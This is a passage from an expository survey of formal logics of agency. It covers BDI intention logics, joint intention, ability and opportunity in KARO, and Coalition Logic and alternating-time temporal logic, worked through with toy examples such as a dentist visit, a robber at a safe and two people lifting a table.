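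Cohen and Levesque assumed that agents eventually drop every goal of achieving something later. From this they proved that φ will come true if an agent has a persistent goal of φ, has only correct beliefs about φ, and will not, before dropping the goal, come to believe that φ will never be true. The agent must eventually drop the goal, but it can do so only after believing that φ is true or that φ will never be true. The third condition rules out the second belief, so the agent comes to believe φ, and since its belief is correct, φ is true.

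Munindar Singh argued against this theorem with an example that Creel quotes. In the example, Singh adopts the persistent goal that Helmut Kohl, then the German chancellor, be on top of Mount Everest. Singh never concludes that the goal is hopeless, and he makes no mistakes about where Kohl is. The theorem then implies that Kohl will reach the summit, even if Singh does nothing to help and Kohl knows nothing of the goal.

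The proof is valid, so the fault must lie in the assumption. If Kohl stays at home, Singh is never permitted to drop the goal. The assumption rules out keeping a goal for ever, so the theory excludes every world in which Kohl stays at home. A restriction on how long people pursue goals therefore guarantees that they succeed, even though it does not mention what they do or can do.

Singh found two more faults. Under the theory, an agent cannot intend to repeat an action it has just completed. A farmer who has just grown alfalfa and plans to grow it again already believes "I have just grown alfalfa", so he cannot have a persistent goal of making that true. An agent also cannot hold several intentions at once if it does not know which it will fulfil first. Creel replaces the assumption about dropping goals with more limited ones, and has agents intend actions for the sake of particular outcomes.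 The farmer can then intend a second crop of alfalfa for its yield, which he does not have yet.

### Rao and Georgeff: trees within trees

Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, stayed closer to Bratman and gave intention its own operator. Logics with separate operators for belief, desire (or goal) and intention are called BDI logics. BEL φ, GOAL φ and INTEND φ are true when φ is true in all the agent's belief-accessible, goal-accessible and intention-accessible worlds, respectively. Goals here are mutually consistent desires that the agent has chosen.

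Each of these worlds is a tree of possible futures. Rao and Georgeff compare their model to a decision tree in which chance nodes, where the agent does not know the facts, become separate worlds, and decision nodes, where the agent has a choice, become branches within one world. They write "optional" and "inevitable" for the path quantifiers ∃ ("on some branch") and ∀ ("on every branch"). The branches also record whether each attempted action succeeded or failed, since the world after a failed bank robbery differs from one in which the thief never tried.

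Wanting and intending narrow the tree. A sub-world of a world is what remains after removing some of its branches and changing nothing else. Rao and Georgeff impose two conditions:

- Every belief-accessible world has a sub-world that is goal-accessible.
- Every goal-accessible world has a sub-world that is intention-accessible.

Together they imply that an agent who intends ∃F φ believes ∃F φ. Every world the agent believes possible has a goal-accessible sub-world, which has an intention-accessible sub-world. A branch of that last world leads to φ, and pruning only removes branches, so the same branch was in the original world.

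The conditions do not work in the other direction. There may be goal-accessible worlds that are not sub-worlds of anything the agent believes possible, and these solve the dentist problem. A small model with three worlds, simplified from Rao and Georgeff's own, is enough:

| World | Branches | Accessible for |
|---|---|---|
| w1 | Go to the dentist: filled, with pain. Stay at home: neither. | belief |
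| w2 | Go to the dentist: filled, with pain. | goal and intention |
| w3 | Go to the dentist: filled, without pain. | goal and intention |

World w2 is a sub-world of w1, and every world counts as a sub-world of itself, so the model meets both conditions. The patient believes that fillings always hurt, because that is true throughout w1. She intends ∀F filled, because every branch of w2 and w3 leads to a filling. She does not intend ∀F pain, nor even have it as a goal, because w3 contains no pain. This stays true however long she keeps her belief about fillings. She can still use the belief, for instance by bringing a strong painkiller.

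An agent can intend φ without intending what it merely believes φ implies, but it must intend everything φ logically implies. If φ logically implies ψ, then ψ is true wherever φ is, so an agent that intends φ also intends ψ. Rao and Georgeff acknowledge that agents also intend every logical truth. The persistent goal handles logical truths better, since it excludes anything the agent already believes to be true.

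A drawback of w3 is that the patient's goals then include a world she believes impossible, which Cohen and Levesque's realism would exclude. Rao and Georgeff compared the two theories in a second paper, *Asymmetry Thesis and Side-Effect Problems in Linear-Time and Branching-Time Intention Logics* (1991). They concluded that Cohen and Levesque's theory faithfully models some aspects of the asymmetry thesis but leaves some side-effect problems unsolved, whereas their own solves all of these problems but models only a weak form of the thesis.

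Rao and Georgeff's first logic and Cohen and Levesque's theory differ on whether a patient can intend to have a tooth filled when she does not know whether her dentist has retired. In Rao and Georgeff's logic, she cannot intend this until she has found out, because one of the worlds she believes possible has no branch leading to a filling, and so none of that world's sub-worlds has one either. Bratman would let her intend it, since she does not believe that she will fail. Cohen and Levesque's theory also allows this intention, because she can choose among only the worlds in which the dentist is still working. But their theory also makes her choose whatever she believes inevitable, including the pain.

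Rao and Georgeff's second paper combines ideas from both approaches. Meyer and his co-authors describe another compromise, due to Sadek, for worlds that are single lines. It requires only that the chosen worlds and the believed worlds share at least one world. An agent then cannot believe φ and have ¬φ as a goal, but it can believe φ without having φ as a goal. The patient may choose some painful worlds and one painless world, and may leave out all the worlds in which the dentist has retired.

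### Three ways of keeping an intention

Cohen and Levesque wrote persistence into the definition of intention. Rao and Georgeff left it out and added it as a separate axiom, so that they could describe agents with different degrees of commitment. Their axioms use a weak "until": φ W ψ means that φ stays true until ψ becomes true, or for ever if ψ never does. All three have the form

INTEND(∀F φ) → ∀(INTEND(∀F φ) W stop)

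and differ only in the condition "stop" that releases the agent.

| Commitment | The agent keeps the intention until | Stop |
|---|---|---|
| Blind | it believes it has succeeded | BEL φ |
| Single-minded | it believes it has succeeded, or no longer believes success is an option | BEL φ ∨ ¬BEL(∃F φ) |
| Open-minded | it believes it has succeeded, or no longer has success as a goal | BEL φ ∨ ¬GOAL(∃F φ) |

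When the single-minded patient learns that no dentist will ever fill her tooth, she may drop the intention. The open-minded patient may drop it then too, since a goal requires a belief that it is achievable, but she may also drop it because she has decided to have the tooth pulled instead. The blindly committed patient must keep the intention, which requires her to believe that some branch still leads to a filling, so she can never accept that the filling has become impossible. Rao and Georgeff find a mixed strategy particularly interesting, in which an agent is open-minded about its ends but single-minded about the means it has chosen for them.

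Such strategies correspond to decisions programmers have to make, since a program wastes effort on hopeless plans if it never reconsiders them and gets nothing done if it always does. Theory and programming had nevertheless advanced with little or no connection, according to Rao and Georgeff (1995), who set out to integrate them in *BDI Agents*.

Rao and Georgeff also assume that on every branch the agent eventually drops each intention. For a blindly committed agent, it follows that INTEND(∀F φ) implies ∀F BEL φ, because such an agent drops the intention only when it believes φ. If the agent's beliefs are always true, ∀F φ follows as well. This is the same problem as in the example of Kohl on Everest, and Rao and Georgeff noticed it themselves. Their logic contains an axiom that an agent performs any basic action it intends to perform next, but the proof never uses this axiom, so the agent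 succeeds whether or not it acts on its intentions.

Rao and Georgeff therefore proved another theorem, for a single-minded agent that performs only intended actions and keeps its beliefs about reaching φ after each action. Such an agent comes to believe φ, and if its beliefs are true, it achieves φ. They consider it reasonable to expect an agent to keep these beliefs in a world without surprises. But other agents often cause surprises, and the theorem does not help determine when an agent's plan can withstand them.

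### A path is not a strategy

After the banker has set the code, the robber believes two worlds possible, one with code 0 and one with code 1, and each has a branch on which the safe opens. If we prune the first world so that he types 0 and the second so that he types 1, and take the results as his goal- and intention-accessible worlds, then he intends ∀F open and the model satisfies both sub-world conditions. But he does not intend to type either digit, because he types 0 in one intention-accessible world and 1 in the other. The axiom that leads from intention to action therefore does not apply. Moore had required a single action that works in every state the agent cannot rule out, whereas the sub-world conditions require only some branch in each world, and the branch may differ between worlds.

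Another agent's simultaneous action can be an obstacle, as ignorance can. Suppose the banker sets the code at the same moment as the robber types. Rao and Georgeff cover only one agent performing one action at a time, but they explain how to extend their formalism by labelling each transition with the events that occur and the agents who perform them. The tree then has four branches, two ending with an open safe and two with the robber in jail. The robber correctly believes ∃F open, and his intention-accessible world can keep the two branches where the safe opens and leave out the others.

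The robber cannot do that pruning by his own choice. If he types 0, he removes the two branches on which he types 1, but one of the remaining branches still ends in jail, and only the banker can remove it. The definition of a sub-world does not distinguish branches the agent can avoid from branches that another agent, or bad luck, may force on it. A single-minded robber will therefore keep his intention as long as he believes the banker might pick the matching digit.

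Cohen and Levesque's worlds contain even less of what a logic of ability needs, because each is a single line of events, and HAPPENS describes what will occur on it, not what the agent could have done instead. To express that the robber can secure an open safe, a logic needs Brown's condition that the robber has an option that leads to an open safe in every outcome. For a plan of several steps, the robber needs a strategy that leads to an open safe whatever the banker does along the way.

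## Joint intention and ability in one theory, 1990 to 2001

### Two people and a table

The banker can stop the robber from succeeding, but other agents can also help an agent succeed. Suppose a heavy table stands in a corridor too narrow to get past it, so Ann can reach only one end and Ben only the other. They have to lift the table onto two blocks before the floor floods. Each intends that the table be lifted and knows that the other intends it too.

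This does not yet make them a team. Wooldridge and Jennings, in *The Cooperative Problem-Solving Process* (1999), use an example from the philosopher John Searle in which people sitting in a park all run to the same tree when it starts to rain. Each simply wants to stay dry. Dancers whose choreography ends at the tree would make the same movements in pursuit of a shared goal. Coordination is not enough either. Cohen and Levesque, in *Teamwork* (1991), note that drivers in ordinary traffic coordinate by following signs and rules without any teamwork, whereas drivers in a convoy do act together.

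Levesque and colleagues show what can go wrong when the intentions remain individual. If Ann feels a table leg crack and concludes that the table will never go up, she must abandon her intention, since a rational agent drops a goal it believes impossible. But nothing requires her to tell Ben, who goes on lifting. Cooperation can also fail when the table is sound. If Ann pauses to change her grip, Ben may think she has given up. Even if he would not, Ann cannot be sure of that, so she may not dare to pause. In their own example, a driver following another car home has engine trouble but does not want to pull over, in case the driver in front thinks he now knows the way.

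### The duty to tell

An obvious remedy is to treat Ann and Ben as one agent with a persistent goal, using Cohen and Levesque's definition with mutual belief, the counterpart of common knowledge, in place of belief. Ann and Ben would then have to keep their shared goal until they mutually believed that the table was up or never would be.

Levesque and colleagues credit Henry Kautz with noticing the flaw in this definition. When Ann privately concludes that the table will never go up, she drops the goal, so she and Ben no longer share it. But they have no mutual belief that would release them. They have stopped sharing the goal earlier than the definition allows, so by this definition they were never jointly committed. A single agent does not face this difficulty, because its own belief that the goal is impossible is enough to release it.

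The solution is to weaken what each may assume about the other. Ann has a *weak goal* of φ if one of the following is true:

- She does not believe φ, and she has the goal that φ will come true.
- She believes φ, and she has the goal that she and Ben will mutually believe φ.
- She believes that φ will never be true, and she has the goal that she and Ben will mutually believe this.

Ann and Ben have a *joint persistent goal* of φ when

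1. they mutually believe that φ is false now;
2. they mutually believe that each has the goal that φ will come true;
3. until they mutually believe that φ is true or that it never will be, they mutually believe that each has a weak goal of φ.

As in the individual case, the definition may include a reason q for having the goal. The agents can then also drop the goal if they mutually believe that q is false.

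Suppose again that Ann feels the leg crack. She drops the goal of raising the table, which ends the joint persistent goal. But part 3 still applies, because she and Ben do not yet mutually believe that the task is impossible. She can now have only the third kind of weak goal, so she is committed to making Ben aware of the problem until they mutually believe that the table will never go up. She must also tell Ben if she sees that the table is safely up and he cannot see it. Levesque and colleagues use this requirement to explain why contracts normally specify concrete deliverables. A party has to do the work and also show that it has done it.

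Part 3 also gives each of them an individual commitment. While Ann believes neither that the table is up nor that it never will be, she and Ben cannot mutually believe either. The only weak goal open to her is then the ordinary goal, so she must keep it, even if she suspects that Ben has stopped or is about to tell her to stop. Levesque and colleagues argue that this is rational, although it looks wasteful. Ann can rely on Ben to tell her if the task is hopeless, and their joint work would fail if each of them gave up at the first doubt.

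Partners have a *joint intention* to do an action when they have a joint persistent goal to have done it while mutually believing throughout that they are doing it. They therefore need signals such as "ready" at the start and "uh-huh" along the way. Even with a joint intention, Ann may refuse to lift her end if she discovers that Ben cannot lift his, since raising one end alone may achieve nothing.

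The theory assumes that the partners can always reach the mutual belief they need, but as the e-mail about dinner illustrated, they cannot do so by exchanging messages that may get lost. Levesque and colleagues suggest using q to avoid this problem, for example by setting an expiry date for the commitment. Suspicion is harder to deal with. If Ann merely believes that Ben suspects her of not wanting to help, they do not mutually believe that they share the goal, so they have no joint commitment, however willing both are.

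A shared goal can also leave open who does what. In *Logics of individual and collective intentionality*, Herzig and Lorini (2009) imagine two people looking after a plant that survives if exactly one of them waters it and dies if both or neither do. Both may intend that together they keep it alive, and this may be common knowledge between them, yet both may water it. Following Bratman, Herzig and Lorini therefore distinguish a joint goal from a joint plan. In a joint plan, each person intends that they perform a particular combination of actions, such as "I water and you do nothing", and these intentions are common knowledge.

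### From one agent's goal to a team

Partners can have a joint persistent goal as long as they do not believe it impossible, even if they are unable to achieve it. The definition also does not explain how they came to share the goal. Wooldridge and Jennings set out to describe the whole process of cooperation in four stages: recognising the potential for cooperation, forming a team, agreeing on a plan and carrying it out. They assume that agents are autonomous, so an agent may refuse to help.

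In their models, time branches into the future, and each step along a branch is one basic action by one agent. A sequence of actions α *achieves* φ if α can happen next and φ is true after it on every path on which it does. They then adapt Moore's definition of ability:

Able₁(i, φ) is true if there is a sequence α such that i correctly believes that i is the only agent of α and that α achieves φ.

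As in Moore's theory, the agent must have a particular sequence in mind. An agent is able to achieve φ if it satisfies this condition either for φ or for "Able₁(i, φ)". In the second case, it can put itself in a position to achieve φ. This definition allows only one such preparatory stage, while Moore's allows any number. If the robber must read a slip to learn which drawer contains the code, and then open that drawer to read the code, he does not count as able to open the safe under this definition. For a group, Wooldridge and Jennings replace belief with mutual belief and require the members of the group to be exactly the agents of α.

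An agent i then sees potential for cooperation towards φ when all of these hold:

- It has φ as a goal and believes that φ is false now.
- There is a particular group that it believes can jointly achieve φ.
- Either it is unable to achieve φ alone, or it would rather not perform any action of its own that it believes would achieve φ.

The last condition covers an agent that could lift a heavy object alone but would hurt its back.

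Suppose Ann has the goal φ, that the table is on the blocks. She cannot achieve it alone because she cannot reach the far end. She and Ben mutually believe that the table will be on the blocks if they raise their ends one after the other, in either order. Ann therefore sees potential for cooperation with Ben.

She then tries to form a team by asking Ben to help. She hopes they will come to mutually believe that they can put the table on the blocks together and that each is committed to doing so for as long as she wants it done. If Ben refuses, she will at least have tried to establish between them that she wants the table there and believes they can do it.

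If Ben agrees, they still have to choose between the two sequences. Wooldridge and Jennings consider a full theory of negotiation too complex to attempt, so they assume that members make their preferences known and that, even if the talks fail, at least one member has proposed a plan which that member believes would work. Suppose Ben wants Ann to lift first, and she agrees. They are now a team, since they jointly intend a sequence that they mutually believe achieves φ. If a block splits under Ben's end and he decides that the job is impossible, he must tell Ann. She must likewise tell him if she no longer wants the table raised.

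These duties come from what Wooldridge and Jennings call a *convention*, which is a set of rules. Each rule pairs a condition with a goal the agent must adopt when it believes the condition is true. Levesque and colleagues build one convention into the definition of joint commitment, but Wooldridge and Jennings keep the convention separate so that a designer can choose different rules for different kinds of teamwork.

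Their account of recognition assumes a lot before the agents have spoken. They admit that Ann must already have a particular group in mind, so she cannot broadcast a request to anyone who might help. Yet cooperation begins with such a broadcast in the Contract Net protocol, one of the systems from which they derived their four stages. They also define joint ability in terms of mutual belief, and prove that a group that has joint ability mutually believes that it does. So if Ann is right that she and Ben can raise the table, she and Ben already mutually believe that they can, which is part of what she hopes to bring about by asking him. If Ben does not yet know how they could do it, she sees no potential for cooperation with him, unless they already mutually believe that some joint first step, such as talking it over, would give them a plan.

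Wooldridge's book *Reasoning about Rational Agents* (2000) expresses the four-stage model in a logic called LORA (Logic of Rational Agents). The 1999 model takes only belief and goals as primitive and treats an individual's intention as the joint intention of a group with one member. LORA instead has separate operators for belief, desire and intention, as in Rao and Georgeff's work. It also includes branching time, actions, and quantifiers over agents and groups.

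### Ability and opportunity in KARO

In the 1990s, Wiebe van der Hoek, Bernd van Linder and John-Jules Meyer developed KARO, a framework whose name stands for knowledge, abilities, results and opportunities. Its main innovation is to split Moore's single condition into parts. *Ability* concerns the agent, including its strength, skill and perhaps its moral scruples. *Opportunity* concerns the circumstances. If someone bolts the table to the floor, Ben still has the ability to lift his end but loses the opportunity. If he sprains his wrist instead, he loses the ability but still has the opportunity.

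The language has an operator for each:

- A_i α means that agent i has the ability to do α.
- ⟨do_i(α)⟩φ means that i has the opportunity to do α and that φ would be true as a result.

An action is a *practical possibility* for bringing about φ when both hold. An agent *can* bring about φ by an action when it knows this:

PracPoss_i(α, φ) = A_i α ∧ ⟨do_i(α)⟩φ

Can_i(α, φ) = K_i PracPoss_i(α, φ)

When the banker has set the code to 0, the robber has the ability and the opportunity to type either digit. Typing 0 would open the safe, so it is a practical possibility for opening it. But the robber does not know this, because he cannot rule out that the code is 1, so "can" is false for typing 0. It is also false for typing 1. If he learns the code, his ability and opportunity do not change, but he can now open the safe by typing 0.

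Commitment builds on this definition. An agent's wish becomes a goal if the agent has selected it, it is not yet fulfilled, and some sequence of the agent's actions is a practical possibility for fulfilling it. The agent has a possible intention to do α for the sake of φ if it knows that φ is one of its goals and it can bring about φ by doing α. It may then commit itself to α, which puts α on its agenda. It may remove α once α no longer serves any of its goals in this way.

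KARO therefore requires an agent to know more than the single-agent theories of intention do. Cohen and Levesque allow a patient to intend to have her tooth filled without knowing whether her dentist has retired. In KARO, she cannot commit to visiting the dentist for a filling until she knows that the visit would lead to one. This prevents agents from making commitments they cannot fulfil, but it also excludes the many reasonable plans that people make without being sure of success.

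Khan (2007), in *Agent Programming Languages with Declarative Goals*, makes the practical objection that if ability is primitive, a designer has to specify, for every agent, state and basic action, whether the agent is capable of that action. In KARO, dialling each possible combination is a separate action for which ability must be specified separately, whereas in Moore's theory someone who knows how to dial and knows the combination is able to dial it. Khan notes that treating ability as primitive is also more flexible, since a designer can easily include moral capacity, for example.

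### Plans without opponents

By 2000, logicians could describe in a single language what agents know or believe, what they can do and what they intend. Wooldridge and Jennings could also state when a rational agent should ask for help and when it should report a failure. They offered their theory as a specification for designers, because the logic was too complex for a program to execute directly.

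These theories, however, define ability relative to a particular action or plan and do not consider what other agents might do to frustrate it. Suppose Carl can kick away Ann's block as soon as she has put her end of the table on it. In Wooldridge and Jennings's model, the state after Ann's lift has a branch on which Ben lifts next and another on which Carl kicks the block. A sequence achieves φ if φ is true wherever the sequence happens. The sequence "Ann lifts, then Ben lifts" does not happen on Carl's branch, so that branch does not count against it. Ann and Ben are therefore jointly able to raise the table, even though Carl can always stop them. Their joint ability implies only that the table goes up on at least one possible path.

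Simultaneous action causes a related problem because each step in the model is one agent's action. Ann and Ben can raise the table only by taking turns, not by lifting both ends at once, although one of Wooldridge and Jennings's introductory examples is people moving a heavy object together. Levesque and colleagues can express that two actions occur together, but they have no operator for what a team can guarantee. KARO's opportunity operator gives the result of one agent's action in a given state, so it does not fit cases where the result depends on what two agents do at once, such as when the banker sets the code while the robber types.

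Wooldridge and Jennings had rejected game theory, which studies such interactions. They objected that it needs a numerical payoff for every outcome, which is impractical for many real problems, and that it does not cover how an agent is to compute what to do. But whether Carl can stop Ann and Ben depends only on which actions each of them can take and what results from each combination, not on anyone's payoffs.

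Van der Hoek and Wooldridge's survey *Multi-Agent Systems* (2008) accordingly divides the field into two groups of approaches. The first, which includes KARO and the logics of intention, represents agents' mental states and how these lead to action. The second represents the strategic structure of the environment, meaning the powers that agents have alone or in coalitions. Under the second, Ann and Ben are able to raise the table only if they have a joint strategy that works whatever Carl does.

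## Coalition Logic and alternating-time temporal logic, from 1997

### Powers that come from the rules

Coalition Logic and alternating-time temporal logic, which appeared between 1997 and 2002, describe what each group of agents can bring about under the rules of an interaction. Neither logic represents belief, desire or intention.

Voting rules are a simple case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasoning About Power in Games* (2017) uses the Treaty of Rome, under which the six founding members of the European Economic Community voted from 1958 to 1973. France, Germany and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands two each, and Luxembourg one. A proposal from the Commission needed 12 of these 17 votes. The numbers alone determine what each coalition could do:

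| Coalition | Votes | Could it ensure adoption? | Could it block adoption? |
|---|---|---|---|
| France, Germany, Italy | 12 | Yes | Yes |
| France, Germany | 8 | No | Yes, the others had only 9 |
| France | 4 | No | No, the others had 13 |
| Luxembourg | 1 | No | No, the others had 16 |

Marc Pauly designed Coalition Logic for procedures of this kind. Pauly's *Modeling Coalitional Power in Modal Logic* (1999) gave an early version, and the journal paper *A Modal Logic for Coalitional Power in Games* (2002) followed. The title of Pauly's dissertation, *Logic for Social Software* (2001), uses Rohit Parikh's term for studying social procedures, such as voting or dividing a cake, with the formal methods of computer science.

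Alternating-time temporal logic (ATL) came from the verification of hardware and software. Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman presented it at a conference in 1997 and published the full version, *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic*, in 2002. They contrast closed systems, whose behaviour depends only on their own state, with open systems, which interact with an environment. For a closed system, an engineer can ask whether all possible runs have some property or whether at least one does. For an open system, the engineer can also ask whether the system can make its own choices so that the property holds whatever the environment does.

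### Concurrent game structures

ATL formulas are true or false at the states of a concurrent game structure, which consists of

- a finite set of agents and a finite set of states;
- a valuation, which fixes the basic facts true at each state;
- for each agent at each state, one or more available actions;
- a transition function, which gives exactly one next state for each combination of one action per agent.

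All agents act simultaneously. Turn-based games are a special case in which only one agent has more than one action at each state. The environment can be one of the agents.

A strategy for an agent prescribes an action after every finite history, meaning the sequence of states so far. When all members of a coalition A follow strategies, the actions of everyone else remain open, so more than one path may be possible. These paths are the outcome paths of A's joint strategy. The truth clauses are:

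- ⟨⟨A⟩⟩X φ is true at s if and only if A has a joint strategy such that, on every outcome path from s, φ is true at the next state.
- ⟨⟨A⟩⟩G φ is true at s if and only if A has a joint strategy such that, on every outcome path from s, φ is true at every state.
- ⟨⟨A⟩⟩(φ U ψ) is true at s if and only if A has a joint strategy such that every outcome path from s reaches a state where ψ is true, and φ is true at every state before it.

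The formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩F φ, "A can make φ true eventually", is "until" with a trivial condition on the earlier states. The clauses have the same form as Brown's definition, with strategies in place of options and paths in place of outcomes.

Ann and Ben can now lift both ends of the table in one joint action. If Carl can always kick a block away at the same moment, every joint strategy of Ann and Ben has an outcome path on which the table never ends up on the blocks. So ⟨⟨Ann, Ben⟩⟩F up is false, although ⟨⟨Ann, Ben, Carl⟩⟩F up is true. Wooldridge and Jennings's definition could not make this distinction.

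The path quantifiers of CTL are the two extreme cases. The empty coalition has no actions to choose, so every path is an outcome path, and ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩ means the same as ∀, "on every path". The grand coalition N, which contains all the agents, chooses the whole joint action at each step, so each of its joint strategies has a single outcome path. N can choose any path, so ⟨⟨N⟩⟩ means the same as ∃, "on some path". CTL is the part of ATL that uses only these two coalitions.

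Alur and colleagues show what CTL misses with a protocol for processors that share memory. Its designers wanted to make sure that no processor a would ever lose access to a memory cell for good, and they checked this formula:

∀G(∃F read ∧ ∃F write)

The formula with ∃ means only that a can always eventually read and write if all the processors cooperate. The ATL version replaces ∃ with ⟨⟨a⟩⟩, which means that a can get access whatever the other processors do.

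Another of their examples is a train that must ask a controller for permission to enter a crossing. The controller may grant, refuse or delay the request. The train has no strategy that guarantees entry, since the controller can refuse every time. But if we exclude paths on which the controller considers requests infinitely often but grants only finitely many, the train can guarantee entry by asking again after each refusal and going in once it has permission. An assumption about how another agent will behave can give an agent an ability that it would otherwise lack. A weaker assumption, which requires the controller to act only if a request stays pending without interruption, does not help the train, because each refusal ends the request.

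### Computing what the robber can force

We can work through ATL's model-checking algorithm with an example in which the banker sets the code first and the robber sees it. An ATL strategy can prescribe different actions at any two different states, so the robber can type 0 at the state "code 0" and 1 at the state "code 1". A robber who cannot see the code cannot follow this strategy, so logics that add knowledge to ATL must exclude it in that case.

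The algorithm uses one basic operation, Pre(A, S), which gives the states where coalition A has a joint action that makes the next state fall in the set S whatever the other agents do. To find where ⟨⟨r⟩⟩F open is true, the algorithm starts with the states where the safe is open and keeps adding the states from which the robber can force the next state into the set built so far.

| Round | States in the set | Why the new states qualify |
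|---|---|---|
| 0 | open | The safe is already open |
| 1 | open, code 0, code 1 | The robber can type the matching digit |
| 2 | open, code 0, code 1, start | Both of the banker's choices lead to a state already in the set |
| 3 | no change | From jail, the only next state is jail |

The set has reached a fixed point, so the robber can force the safe open from every state except jail. The reasons in the table also give his strategy, which is to wait for the code and then type it. The method works because ⟨⟨A⟩⟩F φ is true exactly when φ is true now or A can force the next state to be one where ⟨⟨A⟩⟩F φ is true. The sets of states in Moore's theory grow the same way, but Moore's agent must know at each stage which action to take.

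For "always", the algorithm removes states instead. To find where the banker can keep the safe shut for ever, ⟨⟨b⟩⟩G ¬open, it begins with the four states where the safe is shut. It first removes code 0 and code 1, because the robber can type the right digit there. It then removes the start, because both of the banker's choices there lead to a removed state, and only jail remains.

So at every state, either the robber can force the safe open or the banker can keep it shut. More generally, when agents take turns, a coalition can achieve any given goal expressible in ATL or the remaining agents can prevent it. This may fail when agents move simultaneously. If the banker sets the code while the robber types, the robber cannot force the safe open and the banker cannot keep it shut.

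To check a longer formula, the algorithm computes the set of states for each of its parts, starting with the smallest, and treats each finished part as a basic fact. Alur and colleagues prove that the check takes time O(m·l), where m is the number of transitions and l is the length of the formula. In the model above, m is 8, with two transitions each from the start, code 0 and code 1, and one each from open and jail. Recomputing the whole set in every round could take longer than O(m·l), so Alur and colleagues split each step into two turns. The coalition chooses its joint action first, and the others respond. They then use a known method that solves such turn-taking games in time proportional to the number of transitions.

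Checking ATL formulas is fast partly because the agents need no memory. ATL lets strategies depend on the whole history, but if a coalition has a winning strategy for an ATL goal, it also has one that depends only on the current state. This is not true of ATL*, an extension in which a coalition's goal can combine several temporal operators, such as "either requests stop or grants never do". Checking ATL* formulas takes doubly exponential time in the worst case. Even for ATL, m can be enormous, because a system described by 30 yes-or-no variables may have over a billion states.

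### Coalition Logic, the one-step fragment

Coalition Logic is the part of ATL in which X is the only temporal operator. Pauly writes [C]φ for what ATL expresses as ⟨⟨C⟩⟩X φ, that C can ensure φ at the next state. Five principles, together with ordinary propositional reasoning and a rule that lets logically equivalent formulas replace each other, generate all its valid formulas:

| Principle | Plain reading |
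|---|---|
| ⟨⟨C⟩⟩X(φ ∧ ψ) → ⟨⟨C⟩⟩X φ | A coalition that can ensure two things together can ensure either one |
| ¬⟨⟨C⟩⟩X ⊥ | No coalition can ensure a contradiction |
| ⟨⟨C⟩⟩X ⊤ | Every coalition can ensure a tautology |
| (⟨⟨C⟩⟩X φ ∧ ⟨⟨D⟩⟩X ψ) → ⟨⟨C ∪ D⟩⟩X(φ ∧ ψ), if C and D have no member in common | Separate coalitions can combine their powers |
| ¬⟨⟨∅⟩⟩X ¬φ → ⟨⟨N⟩⟩X φ | If φ is not certain to be false next, all agents together can make it true |

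The fourth principle, superadditivity, describes how coalitions gain power by acting together. Suppose Ann can ensure that her end of the table is up in the next state, whatever Ben does, and Ben can do the same for his end. If both do so, both ends will be up, whatever anyone else does.

The principle requires separate coalitions because a shared member might need a different action for each goal. Ann and Ben may be able to lift the table, and Ann and Carl a wardrobe, but the three cannot lift both at once if Ann must help with each. In the simplest counterexample, both coalitions consist of the robber alone. At code 0, he can open the safe or get himself jailed, but not both.

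Superadditivity implies that a coalition never loses power by gaining members, since the newcomers can always ensure a tautology. Pauly mentions an apparent counterexample from robot football, in which a team loses its ability to win when a broken robot joins it and blocks the opponents' goal. He adds that a different model may avoid the problem. In a concurrent game structure, the broken robot is on the field whether or not we count it as part of the coalition. The team loses its ability because the robot's arrival changes the game, whereas superadditivity compares coalitions within one game.

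Superadditivity also depends on agents being able to choose independently, as in stit theory. If a doorway is too narrow for two people, Ann and Ben can each go through it, but not both at once. A concurrent game structure must still specify a next state for when both try. *A minimal coalition logic* (2024) drops the assumptions that agents choose independently, that every coalition always has an available joint action, and that a joint action of all agents has a unique outcome. It gives a complete set of principles for the resulting weaker logic.

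Pauly's own proof that his principles are complete uses effectivity functions, which social choice theorists had introduced to study voting in committees. An effectivity function lists, for each coalition, the sets of outcomes to which it can confine the result, without mentioning actions. Pauly stated conditions on these functions that correspond closely to the five principles, and argued that every function that meets these conditions describes the powers of coalitions in some game.

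Goranko, Jamroga and Turrini later showed that this is false for some infinite sets of outcomes. For example, suppose the outcomes are the natural numbers and a single agent can force the result into any infinite set but not into any finite one. These powers satisfy Pauly's conditions if the empty coalition can force every set that omits only finitely many numbers. But no game gives an agent these powers. With no other agents, each of its actions leads to one particular number, so it can force the set containing only that number. The error does not affect the principles of Coalition Logic because, as Wang notes, the same formulas are valid for effectivity functions as for games.

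Kenny's two principles fail in Coalition Logic too. Suppose again that the banker sets the code while the robber types. The robber can ensure "open or jail", because nothing else can happen, but he cannot ensure either outcome alone, so the principle about disjunctions fails. The other principle, φ → Can φ, fails when the two play repeatedly and φ is "the latest attempt opened the safe". After a lucky guess φ is true, but the robber cannot ensure that φ will be true after the next attempt.

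Kenny's principle about disjunctions fails in general, but it holds for the grand coalition. If all agents together can ensure φ ∨ ψ, then they can ensure φ or they can ensure ψ, because each of their joint actions has a single next state, and φ or ψ must be true there. Their ability over one step is therefore an ordinary possibility operator, of the kind that Kenny thought unsuitable for ability.

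### Designing rules to order

Model checking tests whether a given set of rules has some property. Satisfiability checking tests whether any set of rules could have it, and Pauly uses this to formulate the problem of designing a procedure that meets a specification. For Coalition Logic, satisfiability is PSPACE-complete, which means the memory needed grows only polynomially with the length of the formula, although all known algorithms can take exponential time. Pauly found that for some kinds of procedure, reasoning about individuals is easier than reasoning about groups, assuming that the complexity classes NP and PSPACE differ.

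Valentin Goranko and Govert van Drimmelen proved in 2006 that satisfiability for ATL with a fixed set of agents is EXPTIME-complete, so every algorithm for it takes exponential time in the worst case. They also gave ATL a complete set of axioms. The complexity of satisfiability differs between the two logics because a Coalition Logic formula with three nested operators concerns only the next three steps, while a single "always" in ATL concerns infinitely many.

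The set of agents can affect the answer, as this formula shows:

¬⟨⟨a⟩⟩X p ∧ ¬⟨⟨a⟩⟩X ¬p

If a is the only agent, the formula cannot be true, because each of a's actions leads to one state, where p is either true or false. It can be true if there is a second agent, as when the banker and the robber choose simultaneously. Also in 2006, Dirk Walther, Carsten Lutz, Frank Wolter and Michael Wooldridge extended the EXPTIME result to the case where the designer may add agents that the formula does not mention.

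### Being able to act and acting

Coalition Logic and stit theory share the idea that a choice leaves some outcomes open, and Jan Broersen, Andreas Herzig and Nicolas Troquard made the connection exact in 2006. They translated Coalition Logic into a version of stit in which time moves in discrete steps and the choices of all agents together settle the next state. The key clause is:

⟨⟨A⟩⟩X φ becomes ◇[A stit]X φ

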